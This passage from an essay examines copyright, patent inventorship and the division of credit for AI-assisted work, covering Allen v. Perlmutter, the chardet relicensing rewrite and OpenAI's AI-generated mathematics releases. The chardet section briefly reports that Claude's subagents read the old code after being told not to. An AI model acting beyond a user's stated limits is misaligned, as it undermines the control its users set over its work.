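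Jason Allen is challenging the Office's position on prompts in a federal court in Colorado. In 2022 he used Midjourney, an image generator, to make a picture that won a prize at a state fair. He entered prompts at least 624 times, chose one of the resulting images, and then retouched and enlarged it. The Office offered to register his own changes if he disclaimed the image Midjourney had produced, but he refused and sued.

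Allen compares Midjourney to a camera, according to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*. The comparison has some force, because the Supreme Court accepted in 1884 that a photographer can be an author even though a machine records the image, and photographers also benefit from luck. The U.S. Copyright Office replies in its *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the photographer in the 1884 case had posed his subject and arranged the costume and light. It likens Allen to a collector who commissions a painting and rejects several attempts before accepting one.

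The Office has the better argument about the version of Midjourney that Allen used. In one of its examples, the prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve quite different pitchers, so whoever typed it can't have decided what they looked like. The Office also found no sign that Allen's first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney processed the last one. Allen refused to reveal his final prompt, saying that this would be like explaining a magic trick, so the Office couldn't compare it with the image.

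The Office says that the case doesn't concern newer models that can edit an image step by step. Coding agents work similarly, usually keeping most of a file and changing what the user asks. A programmer who directs fifty such revisions has more control over the code than Allen had over his picture. But if she only describes what the program should do, *S.O.S. v. Payday* still weighs against her claim to authorship.

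Both sides have asked the judge to decide the case without a trial, Allen in August 2025 and the Office in January 2026. As of December 2026, the judge does not appear to have ruled.

### Britain and China

Since 1988, British law has protected some works that have no human author. Section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act treats the person who made the arrangements necessary to create a computer-generated work as its author. With generative AI, that will usually be the person who enters the prompts, according to RPC's *UK Government's report on copyright and AI*. Computer programs count as literary works in Britain, so a British company could try to use the section to claim copyright in code that its employees had an AI agent write.

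However, the section contradicts itself. It covers only original works, and courts now define an original work as its author's own intellectual creation, reflecting the author's personal choices. It is hard to see how a work with no human author could meet that test. The government thinks a court would probably give the section some meaning, because Parliament intended it to have an effect, but there is almost no case law.

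In March 2026 the UK government proposed removing this protection. Its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* says that 78% of those who answered the relevant questions in an online survey did not want to keep it. That figure partly reflects the large number of responses from the creative industries. A better reason for removal is that the government found minimal evidence that anyone uses the protection. OpenAI said the change wouldn't affect it. As of December 2026, Parliament does not appear to have acted on the proposal.

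Removal would not affect works in which a person used AI as a tool and made the creative choices. It would leave an odd difference between media. The producer of an AI-generated song would still have rights in the recording, because British law protects sound recordings without requiring creativity, but nobody would own an AI-generated poem.

In *Li v. Liu* (2023), the Beijing Internet Court protected an AI-generated image under ordinary copyright law, though its decision doesn't bind other Chinese courts. A man had generated the picture and posted it online, and someone else used it without permission. The court ruled in his favour because his prompts had determined certain details of the picture. The US Copyright Office, by contrast, emphasises what Allen's prompts left undetermined. Any prompt settles some details and leaves others open, so the result depends heavily on which a court considers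 more important.

### The US Patent Office's new guidance

Thaler also applied for patents that named an AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the US appeals court for patent cases held that only natural persons can be inventors. The court did not decide what happens when a person uses AI to invent something and names only themselves as the inventor.

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) first addressed this in February 2024. It borrowed the Pannu factors, a test named after a 1998 case, which courts use to decide whether people who worked together are joint inventors. Each person must:

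1. contribute significantly to conceiving the invention or making it work
2. make a contribution that is not insignificant compared with the whole invention
3. do more than explain well-known ideas to the real inventors

Under the 2024 guidance, examiners applied this test to a person who had worked with an AI system, almost as if the AI were a colleague.

On 28 November 2025, the USPTO withdrew all of the 2024 guidance. The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) explains that an AI system can't be a joint inventor because it is not a person. Joint inventorship therefore doesn't arise when one person works with AI, and examiners should ask only whether that person conceived the invention. The Pannu factors still apply when several people worked on the invention. The USPTO compares AI systems to laboratory equipment and accepts that they may "generate ideas"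 while remaining tools.

The same test applies to design patents, which protect the ornamental appearance of a product. A furniture maker who asks an AI tool for "an elegant chair" and applies for a patent on the first result has to show that she conceived the chair's appearance.

The patent lawyers Rich and Borella (2025) see the new guidance as changing the emphasis but not the law, because it relies on the same court decisions as the old guidance. They expect examiners to be more willing to grant patents. The USPTO presumes that the people named in an application are the true inventors, so an examiner will seldom ask what the AI did. The AI's role is more likely to come up years later, when a competitor accused of infringement argues that the patent is invalid because it names the wrong inventor.

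### The chemist and the molecule

In a hypothetical case, Lena Marsh, a chemist, wants a new drug for gout. She asks an AI system for a molecule that blocks a particular enzyme, dissolves in water and doesn't harm the liver. The system proposes a previously unpublished structure and a way to make it. Her laboratory makes the molecule, and it works.

Before she read the AI's answer, Marsh had what courts call a "general goal or research plan", which is not conception. To conceive a chemical compound, an inventor generally has to know its structure and a way to make it, and Marsh learned both from the AI. If a human colleague had sent her the same answer, the colleague would be the inventor. Her successful tests don't help her claim to inventorship much either, because the government scientists in the AZT case also ran successful tests.

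Her lawyer would reply that she had a complete and definite idea of the molecule as soon as she read the answer. Inventors have always been allowed to take ideas from books, advisers and instruments, and under the guidance they can take them from AI too. But the guidance applies this to a human "who conceived the claimed invention", and whether Marsh did is in dispute. If reading the answer counts as conception, anyone who asks an AI for a molecule and reads its answer is an inventor. Otherwise, a useful drug may have no inventor, in which case its developer could not get a valid patent on the molecule.

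Small changes to the story make the case easier or harder:

- **Marsh changes the molecule.** The AI's version damages liver cells, and she works out which group of atoms to replace. She has a good claim to have invented the improved version, as chemists often do when they start from a known compound. But Mondaq's *USPTO Publishes New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* advises applicants to ensure that a human conceived every element of what they claim, and most of the structure still came from the AI.
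- **Marsh chooses from a list.** The AI proposes 500 molecules, and she picks one for reasons that the AI did not give. Her judgement was essential, but she did not think of the structure.
- **Marsh finds another use.** She realises that the molecule might also treat kidney stones, which the AI had not suggested. She could be the inventor of that treatment even if she did not invent the molecule.

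On the original facts, the older cases seem to be against her. She would probably get the patent anyway, because the USPTO would presume she was the inventor. Her prompts and the AI's answers would be the most important evidence in any later dispute, since they show what she knew before the structure appeared.

### What the medicine company owns

Suppose an American competitor copies the medicine app, and the company that sells it sues under American copyright law. The company's rights probably look like this:

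| Part of the app | Who owns the copyright |
|---|---|
| The product manager's written specification | The company, but only in the text, not in the idea of the app |
| Code that the agent wrote and nobody changed | Probably nobody |
| Code that an employee wrote or creatively rewrote | The company |
| The selection and arrangement of the code | The company, if an employee made creative choices about it |
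| The date library | The volunteers who wrote it |

If an engineer approves an agent's code without changing it, her company may own very little of the program, because approval doesn't make her an author. In *M.G.B. Homes v. Ameron Homes* (1990), a builder gave a drafting firm a rough sketch of a floor plan and approved the finished drawings, and an appeals court held that he was not their author. The agent's provider can't give the company the missing rights, because its terms transfer only whatever rights exist in the code.

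The company would own more if its employees had made more of the detailed choices. Matteo Collina, who designed the architecture and programming interface of his 19,000-line change to Node.js, has a better claim to parts of it than the product manager has to the app. A programmer would have the strongest claim if she wrote out a routine step by step in her own notation and had an agent translate it into a programming language. Her expression would still be perceptible in the result, and the agent's work would be almost as mechanical as the printer's in *Andrien*.

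The company can also protect its unpublished source code as a trade secret, which requires no human author. That would help against an employee who took the code to a competitor, but not against anyone who obtained it lawfully.

### What a registrant must disclose

Copyright exists as soon as someone creates a work, but the owner of an American work generally has to register it before suing. The Copyright Office requires applicants to disclose AI-generated material and exclude it from their claim if there is more than a trivial amount of it.

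The disclosure can be very short. The company might claim "user guide and revisions to computer code" and exclude "computer code generated by AI". It doesn't have to submit its prompts with the application or mark which lines an employee wrote. A competitor could learn from the certificate that some of the code is free to copy, but not which parts, and a court might have to decide which parts those are. A record of which lines the agent wrote, like those that Git AI makes, would then be valuable to the company.

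The Office says it has registered thousands of works made with AI. It relies mostly on applicants to disclose their use of AI, and it learned that Allen had used Midjourney only because his prize got national news coverage. But if an applicant knowingly leaves out information that would have led the Office to refuse registration, a court can treat the registration as invalid. Applicants are most likely to be caught when they sue someone, because the defendant has a strong reason to investigate.

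### Licences for code that nobody owns

An open-source licence gives people permission to copy code as long as they follow its conditions. The conditions only bind people who need that permission. If nobody owns the copyright in a piece of code, anyone can copy it and ignore the conditions.

The loss is small for permissive licences such as the MIT licence, which mainly requires people to keep a copyright notice. It is much larger for copyleft licences such as the GNU General Public License, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. A phone maker that ships a modified Linux kernel has to publish its changes because the kernel's authors can enforce their copyrights.

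AI-written patches don't cancel that duty, because people wrote most of the existing kernel and still own what they wrote. Code without an owner is also compatible with the kernel's licence. But if Ana Ruiz submits a driver that an agent wrote from a short description, a company might be able to take that file alone and sell a modified version without sharing its changes. As agents write more of a project, its copyleft licence protects less of it. A contributor's sign-off certifies the right to submit the code but can't create a copyright in it.

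### The chardet rewrite

Copyleft faces a different threat if people can use AI to replace protected code. Chardet, a library that detects the character encoding of text, gets more than 130 million downloads a month. Mark Pilgrim wrote it in 2006, adapting code from Mozilla, and released it under the GNU Lesser General Public License (LGPL), a milder copyleft licence. Dan Blanchard has maintained it since 2012. The LGPL had kept chardet out of Python's standard library, and Blanchard couldn't change the licence because he didn't own all the code.

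On 2 March 2026 Blanchard released version 7.0.0 under the MIT licence, having rewritten it in five days with Claude Code. Two days later Pilgrim objected that Blanchard had no right to change the licence. Pilgrim argued that calling it a complete rewrite was irrelevant because the maintainers had had "ample exposure" to the original code.

Pilgrim was comparing the rewrite with a clean-room process, in which one team reads the old program and writes a specification, and a second team that has never seen the old code writes the new program. Blanchard concedes in *chardet rewrite controversy* that his process only approximated this. He knew the old code well, and Claude had seen it in training. He told Claude not to look at the old code, but after Claude had written the part that detects encodings, its subagents (helper processes it starts) read a 567-line file from the previous version.

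But American law doesn't require a clean room. To prove copying, Pilgrim would have to show that the new program is substantially similar to the old one in ways that copyright protects. Courts often break a program down into levels, from its general purpose to its individual lines of code. They filter out ideas, standard techniques and anything the task requires, then compare what is left.

Blanchard ran a plagiarism detector on the two versions and found an average similarity of 0.04% and a maximum of 1.30%. The matches were trivial, such as lists of imports. When he compared the previous two versions, the maximum was 80%. But such figures can mislead. Corbet points out in *The relicensing of chardet* (2026) that a translation of chardet into another programming language would also score low, though most people would agree that it derived from the original.

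Blanchard's evidence about structure answers that objection better. The old program ran dozens of detectors side by side and chose the result with the highest confidence, while the new one passes the text through twelve stages in order. He also found that other encoding detectors use similar techniques, which suggests that the task led to them. He is not neutral, but he published the transcripts of his sessions with Claude so that others could check his account.

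Richard Fontana, a co-author of version 3 of the LGPL, saw no basis for concluding that the new version of chardet had to use that licence, since nobody had identified protected material that survived from the old version (quoted in Willison, 2026). In *The Chardet Controversy*, Meeker, a lawyer who specialises in open-source licensing, thinks he is probably right. That seems the best reading of the evidence, though no court appears to have ruled on the dispute.

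tuananh (2026), in *Relicensing with AI-assisted rewrite*, notes that if the new code derives from the old, releasing it under the MIT licence breaches the LGPL, and if AI-written code has no copyright, Blanchard may have nothing to license. Blanchard said he had used Claude partly to keep his memory of the old code from shaping the new code. Shaping it less strengthens his answer to Pilgrim but weakens his claim to be its author. He later switched to 0BSD, a licence with practically no conditions, so it hardly matters whether anyone owns the code. The switch doesn't affect Pilgrim's objection.

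Many critics worried less about chardet than about what others might do with the same method. Companies have rewritten programs to escape licences for decades, but this used to take a team of expensive engineers. If one person can now do it in five days, a copyleft licence may deter few companies that want the code on other terms. Meeker doubts that many will bother, because maintaining a separate version usually costs more than complying with the licence. That may change if agents also do the maintenance. Ben Beasley, who packages chardet for the Linux distribution Fedora, could keep offering the old version for a while, but he expected more such cases (Beasley (2026)).

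Commercial software is exposed in the same way, because copyright covers code as written and not what the code does (Weinberg, 2026). Without copying anything, the medicine company's competitor could describe the app to its own agent and sell the result. The company could not stop this even if its employees had written every line of the original.

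## How credit is divided between people and AI

Someone who owns no part of a program may still deserve credit for it. Dan Blanchard may own little of the new version of chardet, but he decided on the rewrite and directed the AI agent that wrote it. Employers, editors, prize juries and colleagues decide how much credit that deserves, since no statute sets it. They formed their habits of giving credit when the person they praised had usually done the work.

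### Full blame and little credit

*Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, 2023) argues that people who use AI can deserve full blame for a bad result but very little credit for a good one. Carelessness is enough for blame, even if nobody meant any harm, but to deserve credit a person must "exert some effort, or display some form of talent" (quoted by co-author John Danaher in a 2023 post of the same title on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions). Using AI reduces the effort and talent that a good result takes, which makes credit harder to earn, but it doesn't reduce anyone's duty to be careful.

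The engineer who approved the medicine app after four minutes has little claim to a share of any design prize it wins, but her quick approval is the first thing people will hold against her if the app poisons a patient.

Similarly, managers answer for their staff's mistakes and get limited praise for their staff's ideas. The staff get the rest of the praise, but it may go to nobody when an AI agent did the work.

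The argument is weaker on blame than on credit. An engineer whose employer gave her more code than anyone could read may not have been careless, so she might deserve little blame as well as little credit. The asymmetry between blame and credit holds best for people who could have checked the work and chose not to.

### The achievement gap

Three years earlier, Danaher and Nyholm's *Automation, work and the achievement gap* (2020) had described the missing praise as an achievement gap, the counterpart of Matthias's responsibility gap. Such a gap arises when a good result is nobody's achievement. It worries Danaher and Nyholm because they think achievement is a large part of what makes work meaningful. The philosopher Gwen Bradford defines an achievement as a difficult process through which a person competently brings about a product. A translator who approves whatever a machine produces has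 delivered a translation, but the process was hardly difficult and her competence had little to do with the result.

Choosing the problem, directing the work and checking it can also be achievements, and Bradford's two conditions are a fair test of whether they are. Matteo Collina meets both for his change to Node.js, because designing the architecture was hard and he knew how to do it. A reviewer who finds a subtle fault in an agent's code also meets them. A researcher who gives an agent a dataset and asks it to find something publishable does not, although she could truthfully say that she commissioned and approved the work.

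Two philosophers have questioned the idea of an achievement gap. Tigard, in *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, accepts the general worry about automation but thinks talk of gaps rests on ambiguous concepts. Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, separates the weak claim that some achievements may disappear from the strong claim that automation may reduce the chances of achievement overall.

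People can still earn credit for choosing problems, directing agents and checking their answers, but this is only a partial reply to the strong claim. Suppose a firm replaces ten programmers with one person who directs agents. She may achieve more than any of them did, but nine fewer people now have the chance to achieve something in that work. The reply also depends on agents not yet being good at choosing problems and checking answers. If they improve, she will need some other claim to credit.

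### How people assign credit in experiments

Members of Porsdam Mann's group tested the asymmetry on 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore. Participants judged someone who had produced a beneficial or harmful text with an ordinary language model, with a model trained on that person's own earlier writing, or with no AI. They generally gave more credit for a beneficial text produced with the personalised model than with the ordinary one. The type of model made no significant difference to blame for a harmful text, with a partial exception among the Chinese participants. British participants also blamed people more for a harmful text produced with either model than for one produced without AI.

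Earlier effort seems to count, even if the person did nothing extra for this text. In the British result, blame rises when people use AI, whereas the theory predicts that it stays the same.

*The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies, with 30 and 96 participants, in which people produced short texts with a language model's help. Participants mostly did not feel that they owned what the model had written, yet they tended not to name it as an author when they published the text. They were more willing to name a ghostwriter they believed to be human. They felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text, but personalising the model did not change the pattern.

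In *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?* (2025), He, Houde and Weisz asked 155 knowledge workers how much credit a writing partner deserved for various kinds and amounts of help. Participants consistently gave an AI partner less credit than a human partner for an equivalent contribution. This may leave more credit for the user, which would reduce the asymmetry in practice.

The way an AI is described also affects how people divide credit. In 2018 Christie's sold an AI-generated portrait for about $432,000, and people argued over whether to praise the artists who sold it, the programmers whose code the artists had used, or the program itself. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein and colleagues (2020) described the AI in such a case to some participants as a tool and to others as something like an agent. Describing it as an agent led participants to hold the artist less responsible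 and the technologist more responsible. A headline that "an AI" proved a theorem may therefore reduce the credit given to the people involved, even if the article is accurate.

These are judgements about short stories or small writing tasks, mostly by people with nothing at stake. A hiring committee reading a whole file may judge differently. The trust that people lose by disclosing AI use may also affect the committee's judgement.

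### Contributor roles

A byline lists names in an order whose meaning varies between fields. Many journals also publish a statement of each author's contributions, based on the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT), an American national standard since 2022. The taxonomy has 14 roles, including conceptualization, data curation, software, validation and writing the original draft. Each author can have several roles, several authors can share one, and a journal may let them specify whether their part was leading, equal or supporting.

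The CRediT standard for contributor roles was designed for people, and journals bar AI from authorship, so an agent's work either goes unmentioned or is credited to a person. In Dana Whitlock's paper on hospital patients, the agent wrote the analysis code and Whitlock tested it. CRediT's "software" role covers both programming and testing, so she can honestly claim it, but readers will assume that she wrote the code.

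Some researchers have proposed recording the AI's tasks as well. Kari Weaver's Artificial Intelligence Disclosure framework (2024) uses headings modelled on CRediT's, and the Generative AI Delegation Taxonomy (2025) lists tasks that researchers may delegate, with a declaration that the human authors remain responsible for all of them. A combined record for Whitlock's paper might look like this:

| Role | People | AI agent |
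|---|---|---|
| Conceptualization | Whitlock | – |
| Data curation | – | Cleaned the records |
| Software | Whitlock and the statistician tested it | Wrote it |
| Validation | Whitlock and the statistician | – |
| Writing, original draft | Rewrote the discussion | Drafted everything |

The byline would show only the two people's names. The table shows that no person is recorded as having cleaned or checked the records, work in which the agent could have dropped every patient who died. It also shows an employer that the statistician can test a model, but not that she can build one.

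The record of contributors' roles is self-reported, so it may be inaccurate. It also doesn't measure how much work anyone did or how well they did it. "Conceptualization", for example, could mean a year of thought or one sentence typed into a chat window.

### Dividing credit with the Shapley value

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is a measure from game theory of how much each party contributes to a project. It is the average amount a party adds when it joins, taken over every order in which the parties could join one at a time.

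With two parties there are two orders. If v is the value that a given group can produce, the AI's share is:

½ × v(AI) + ½ × [v(AI and person) − v(person)]

Suppose neither a person nor an AI can produce anything alone, but together they produce a working program worth 1. Whoever joins first adds 0 and whoever joins second adds 1, so each gets 0.5 when averaged over the two possible orders.

Now suppose the AI alone would produce 0.8 and the person alone nothing:

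| Who joins first | The AI adds | The person adds |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| The person | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The shares always add up to the total, and a party that never adds anything gets nothing. This is tidier than arguing over bylines, but the shares depend on two decisions made outside the formula.

One is what it means for the AI to work "alone". The figure of 0.8 assumes that the AI already has a task. If somebody has to think of the program before the AI can start, the AI alone produces 0, and the shares return to 0.5 each. Whether the person deserves a tenth of the credit or half of it then depends on whether setting the task counts as her contribution, which is what people disagree about in the debate over achievement.

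The division of credit also depends on who is included. Suppose the program also needs a library that volunteers wrote, and nothing works without it. Averaged over the six orders in which the three parties can be added, the AI and the volunteers each get about 0.47, and the person gets 0.07. The AI's share has fallen by almost half, although the AI did the same work.

These shares of credit are not shares of accountability. Credit in this scheme is a fixed amount, so more for one party means less for another, but several parties can each be fully accountable for the same work. Two engineers who both approved a bridge can each owe a full explanation, just as two manufacturers can each be liable for the full sum under the EU's product liability rules.

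The person's share of the credit would also shrink as the AI improved. If the AI alone could produce a value of 0.98, she would get 0.01 of the credit. She would still have to check the whole program, because the AI can't be held responsible for any part of it.

Shares of harm are also calculated separately from shares of success. Suppose the medicine app poisons a patient only because the agent wrote a fault and the engineer approved it. Neither action would have caused the harm alone, so the agent and the engineer each get 0.5 of the harm, even if the engineer's share of the app's success was 0.1. This describes her influence better, but like Douer and Meyer's measure, it ignores how much time she had.

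### Borrowed ideas in OpenAI's proofs

Mathematicians have had to apply such ideas quickly, because AI systems began solving many famous open problems in 2026. In early August, OpenAI released ten results from its Astra model, which it said cost $2,000 in total. Howlett (2026) reports in *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that two of the most exciting results used recent ideas without properly citing them.

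One result was a better estimate of how tightly balls can fit together in spaces of very many dimensions. The proof depends on an argument that Steven Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator published in 2016, and Miller accused OpenAI of effectively plagiarising it. The other result was the first example of a group, a basic object in algebra, that lacks a property called soficity. Its key step combined ideas from two papers that Andreas Thom co-authored.

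Miller blamed the company for what its model had left out, as the asymmetry predicts. His complaint also shows how much the Shapley calculation depends on which parties are included. If his argument was essential to the proof, he is in the same position as the volunteers with the library.

OpenAI's staff have a better case than the headline suggests. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thought they had done their best to attribute the ideas in the paper itself. He blamed the publicity, which said the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. OpenAI later corrected the wording. Thom called the soficity proof "creative and at the same time elementary", so in his view the model added something of its own to the ideas it borrowed from him.

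In September the dispute turned to priority. Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods* (2026) reports that 24 winners of the Fields Medal, one of mathematics' highest honours, had signed a letter of objection. OpenAI appeared to have beaten Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge to a result they were working on. A rival who simply works faster has done nothing wrong, but it would be different if the rival had seen the unpublished work. In *AI and Mathematical Research*, Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom (2026) want a rule that nobody, including an AI provider, may use access to other people's unpublished ideas to gain priority over them.

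### What mathematicians asked of the labs

After OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an advisory board, they instead formed AGMAI, an independent group of nine hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) stresses that the members take no money from AI companies and remain free to say what they like. The group's recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (AGMAI, 2026), draw on more than 600 replies from mathematicians.

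AGMAI starts from the norm that the authors of a paper understand its argument, have verified it and take full responsibility for it. If a mathematician fully understands an AI-generated proof, that person should publish it in the usual way, submit it to a journal and give talks about it. If nobody understands it, the lab should:

- search the literature and cite whoever first had each idea, even if the model found the idea independently
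- name the model and publish the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost
- explain how the problems were chosen and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve
- help to pay for the work of understanding the proof, without directing it

The list's requests cover much of what a contributor record would contain. The list also places the duty to cite on those better able to do the work, since a lab with a powerful model can search the literature more easily than the people it failed to cite can search hundreds of proofs.

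OpenAI's next release followed a week later, on 6 October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems in it, out of about 4,000 that the company had given its model. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI included complete proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, for 42% of the 372, but supplied the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten.

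Without the prompts, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's own staff suggested the decisive idea or only pasted in the problem. When a company tries 4,000 problems, most of the credit for the choice of problems belongs to the people who posed them.

### The local smoothing conjecture

In 1991 Christopher Sogge conjectured that a wave can focus very sharply only for a short time. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. On 18 October 2026 an OpenAI model proved the conjecture in every dimension, using a newly constructed differential equation, and a Lean version of the proof followed the next day. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report on the release, credits the proof to the model and the earlier work to Sogge, Guth, Wang and Zhang.

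OpenAI published both versions on 26 October. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) calls the company's manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and explains that OpenAI asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups to understand the results. For local smoothing, the experts advised publishing the proof directly and letting mathematicians organise themselves. For a second result, which disproved a well-known hypothesis about how fast computers can solve certain problems, OpenAI invited three named specialists to lead the work. They would be known for explaining a result that a model had found. Two of them, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, had helped to formulate the hypothesis.

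Calling a proof "data" avoids the question of who its author is. The word fairly describes a text that no person yet understands, but researchers who publish data also explain how they obtained it and take responsibility for errors.

IT之家's *OpenAI宣布三项重大科学突破，科研界却不满其成果发布方式* (2026), which relays interviews by The Verge, reports that researchers thought the results important but were irritated by how OpenAI released them. Many asked why the company should pick the experts. The choice affects credit because whoever explains a famous proof first is likely to get the invitations to speak about it. It's hard to fault the choice of Impagliazzo and Paturi on merit, and the local smoothing proof was open to anyone. But AGMAI had asked that the community lead this work, and a company that picks the experts decides who gets the first chance, even if it chooses well. Complaints about secrecy continued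 into November, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

### Formal versions of human proofs

Credit for discovery is easier to settle when AI translates a known proof into a form that a computer can check. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, with help from Richard Taylor on the final version, and a formal proof doesn't change that. Anthropic published the first complete formal proof of the theorem in September 2026. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. In October, Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for which the human proof is about 15,000 pages long. The company's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* describes how its staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days.

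In CRediT's terms, the agents wrote the software, while the original mathematicians keep the credit for the ideas. Other people organised the agents. Somebody also has to check that the formal statement means the same as the theorem, because a computer will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. This check takes expertise but may take little time, so a measure based on effort would undervalue it. Axiom Math's project also found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor, which is itself a contribution to the mathematics.

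Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), by 32 mathematicians who met in October, supports formal proof as a supplement to existing practice. It recommends that subject experts guide and maintain the libraries these proofs depend on.

### Credit for understanding a proof

A published theorem used to be good evidence that its author understood it. Alfes and colleagues argue that this is no longer true, so a result alone can't establish authorship or show how competent a mathematician is. They want people's contributions recorded as openly as possible, including collective ones that nobody can divide between individuals. Allowing for indivisible contributions is a sensible limit on the Shapley approach, which always produces a division.

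Some mathematicians would reserve certain tasks for people as well as giving credit for them. In Proofs and Prompts' *Recommendations on the use of AI for PhD students and supervisors* (2026), a group of geometers insist that mathematicians must decide which questions are important and remain the sole judges of whether a result is interesting. Such a rule would keep some achievements for people however good AI became at the same tasks.

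The Harvard summit's report recommends changing what departments reward, with new incentives for different kinds of scholarly work and credit for taking part in large collaborations. A doctoral student might spend a year working out why the local smoothing proof succeeds and write an account that others can follow. She would have proved nothing new, and none of CRediT's 14 roles would connect her with the original proof. But she would meet both of Bradford's conditions for an achievement, and a hiring committee that took the Harvard report seriously would have a reason to count her work.
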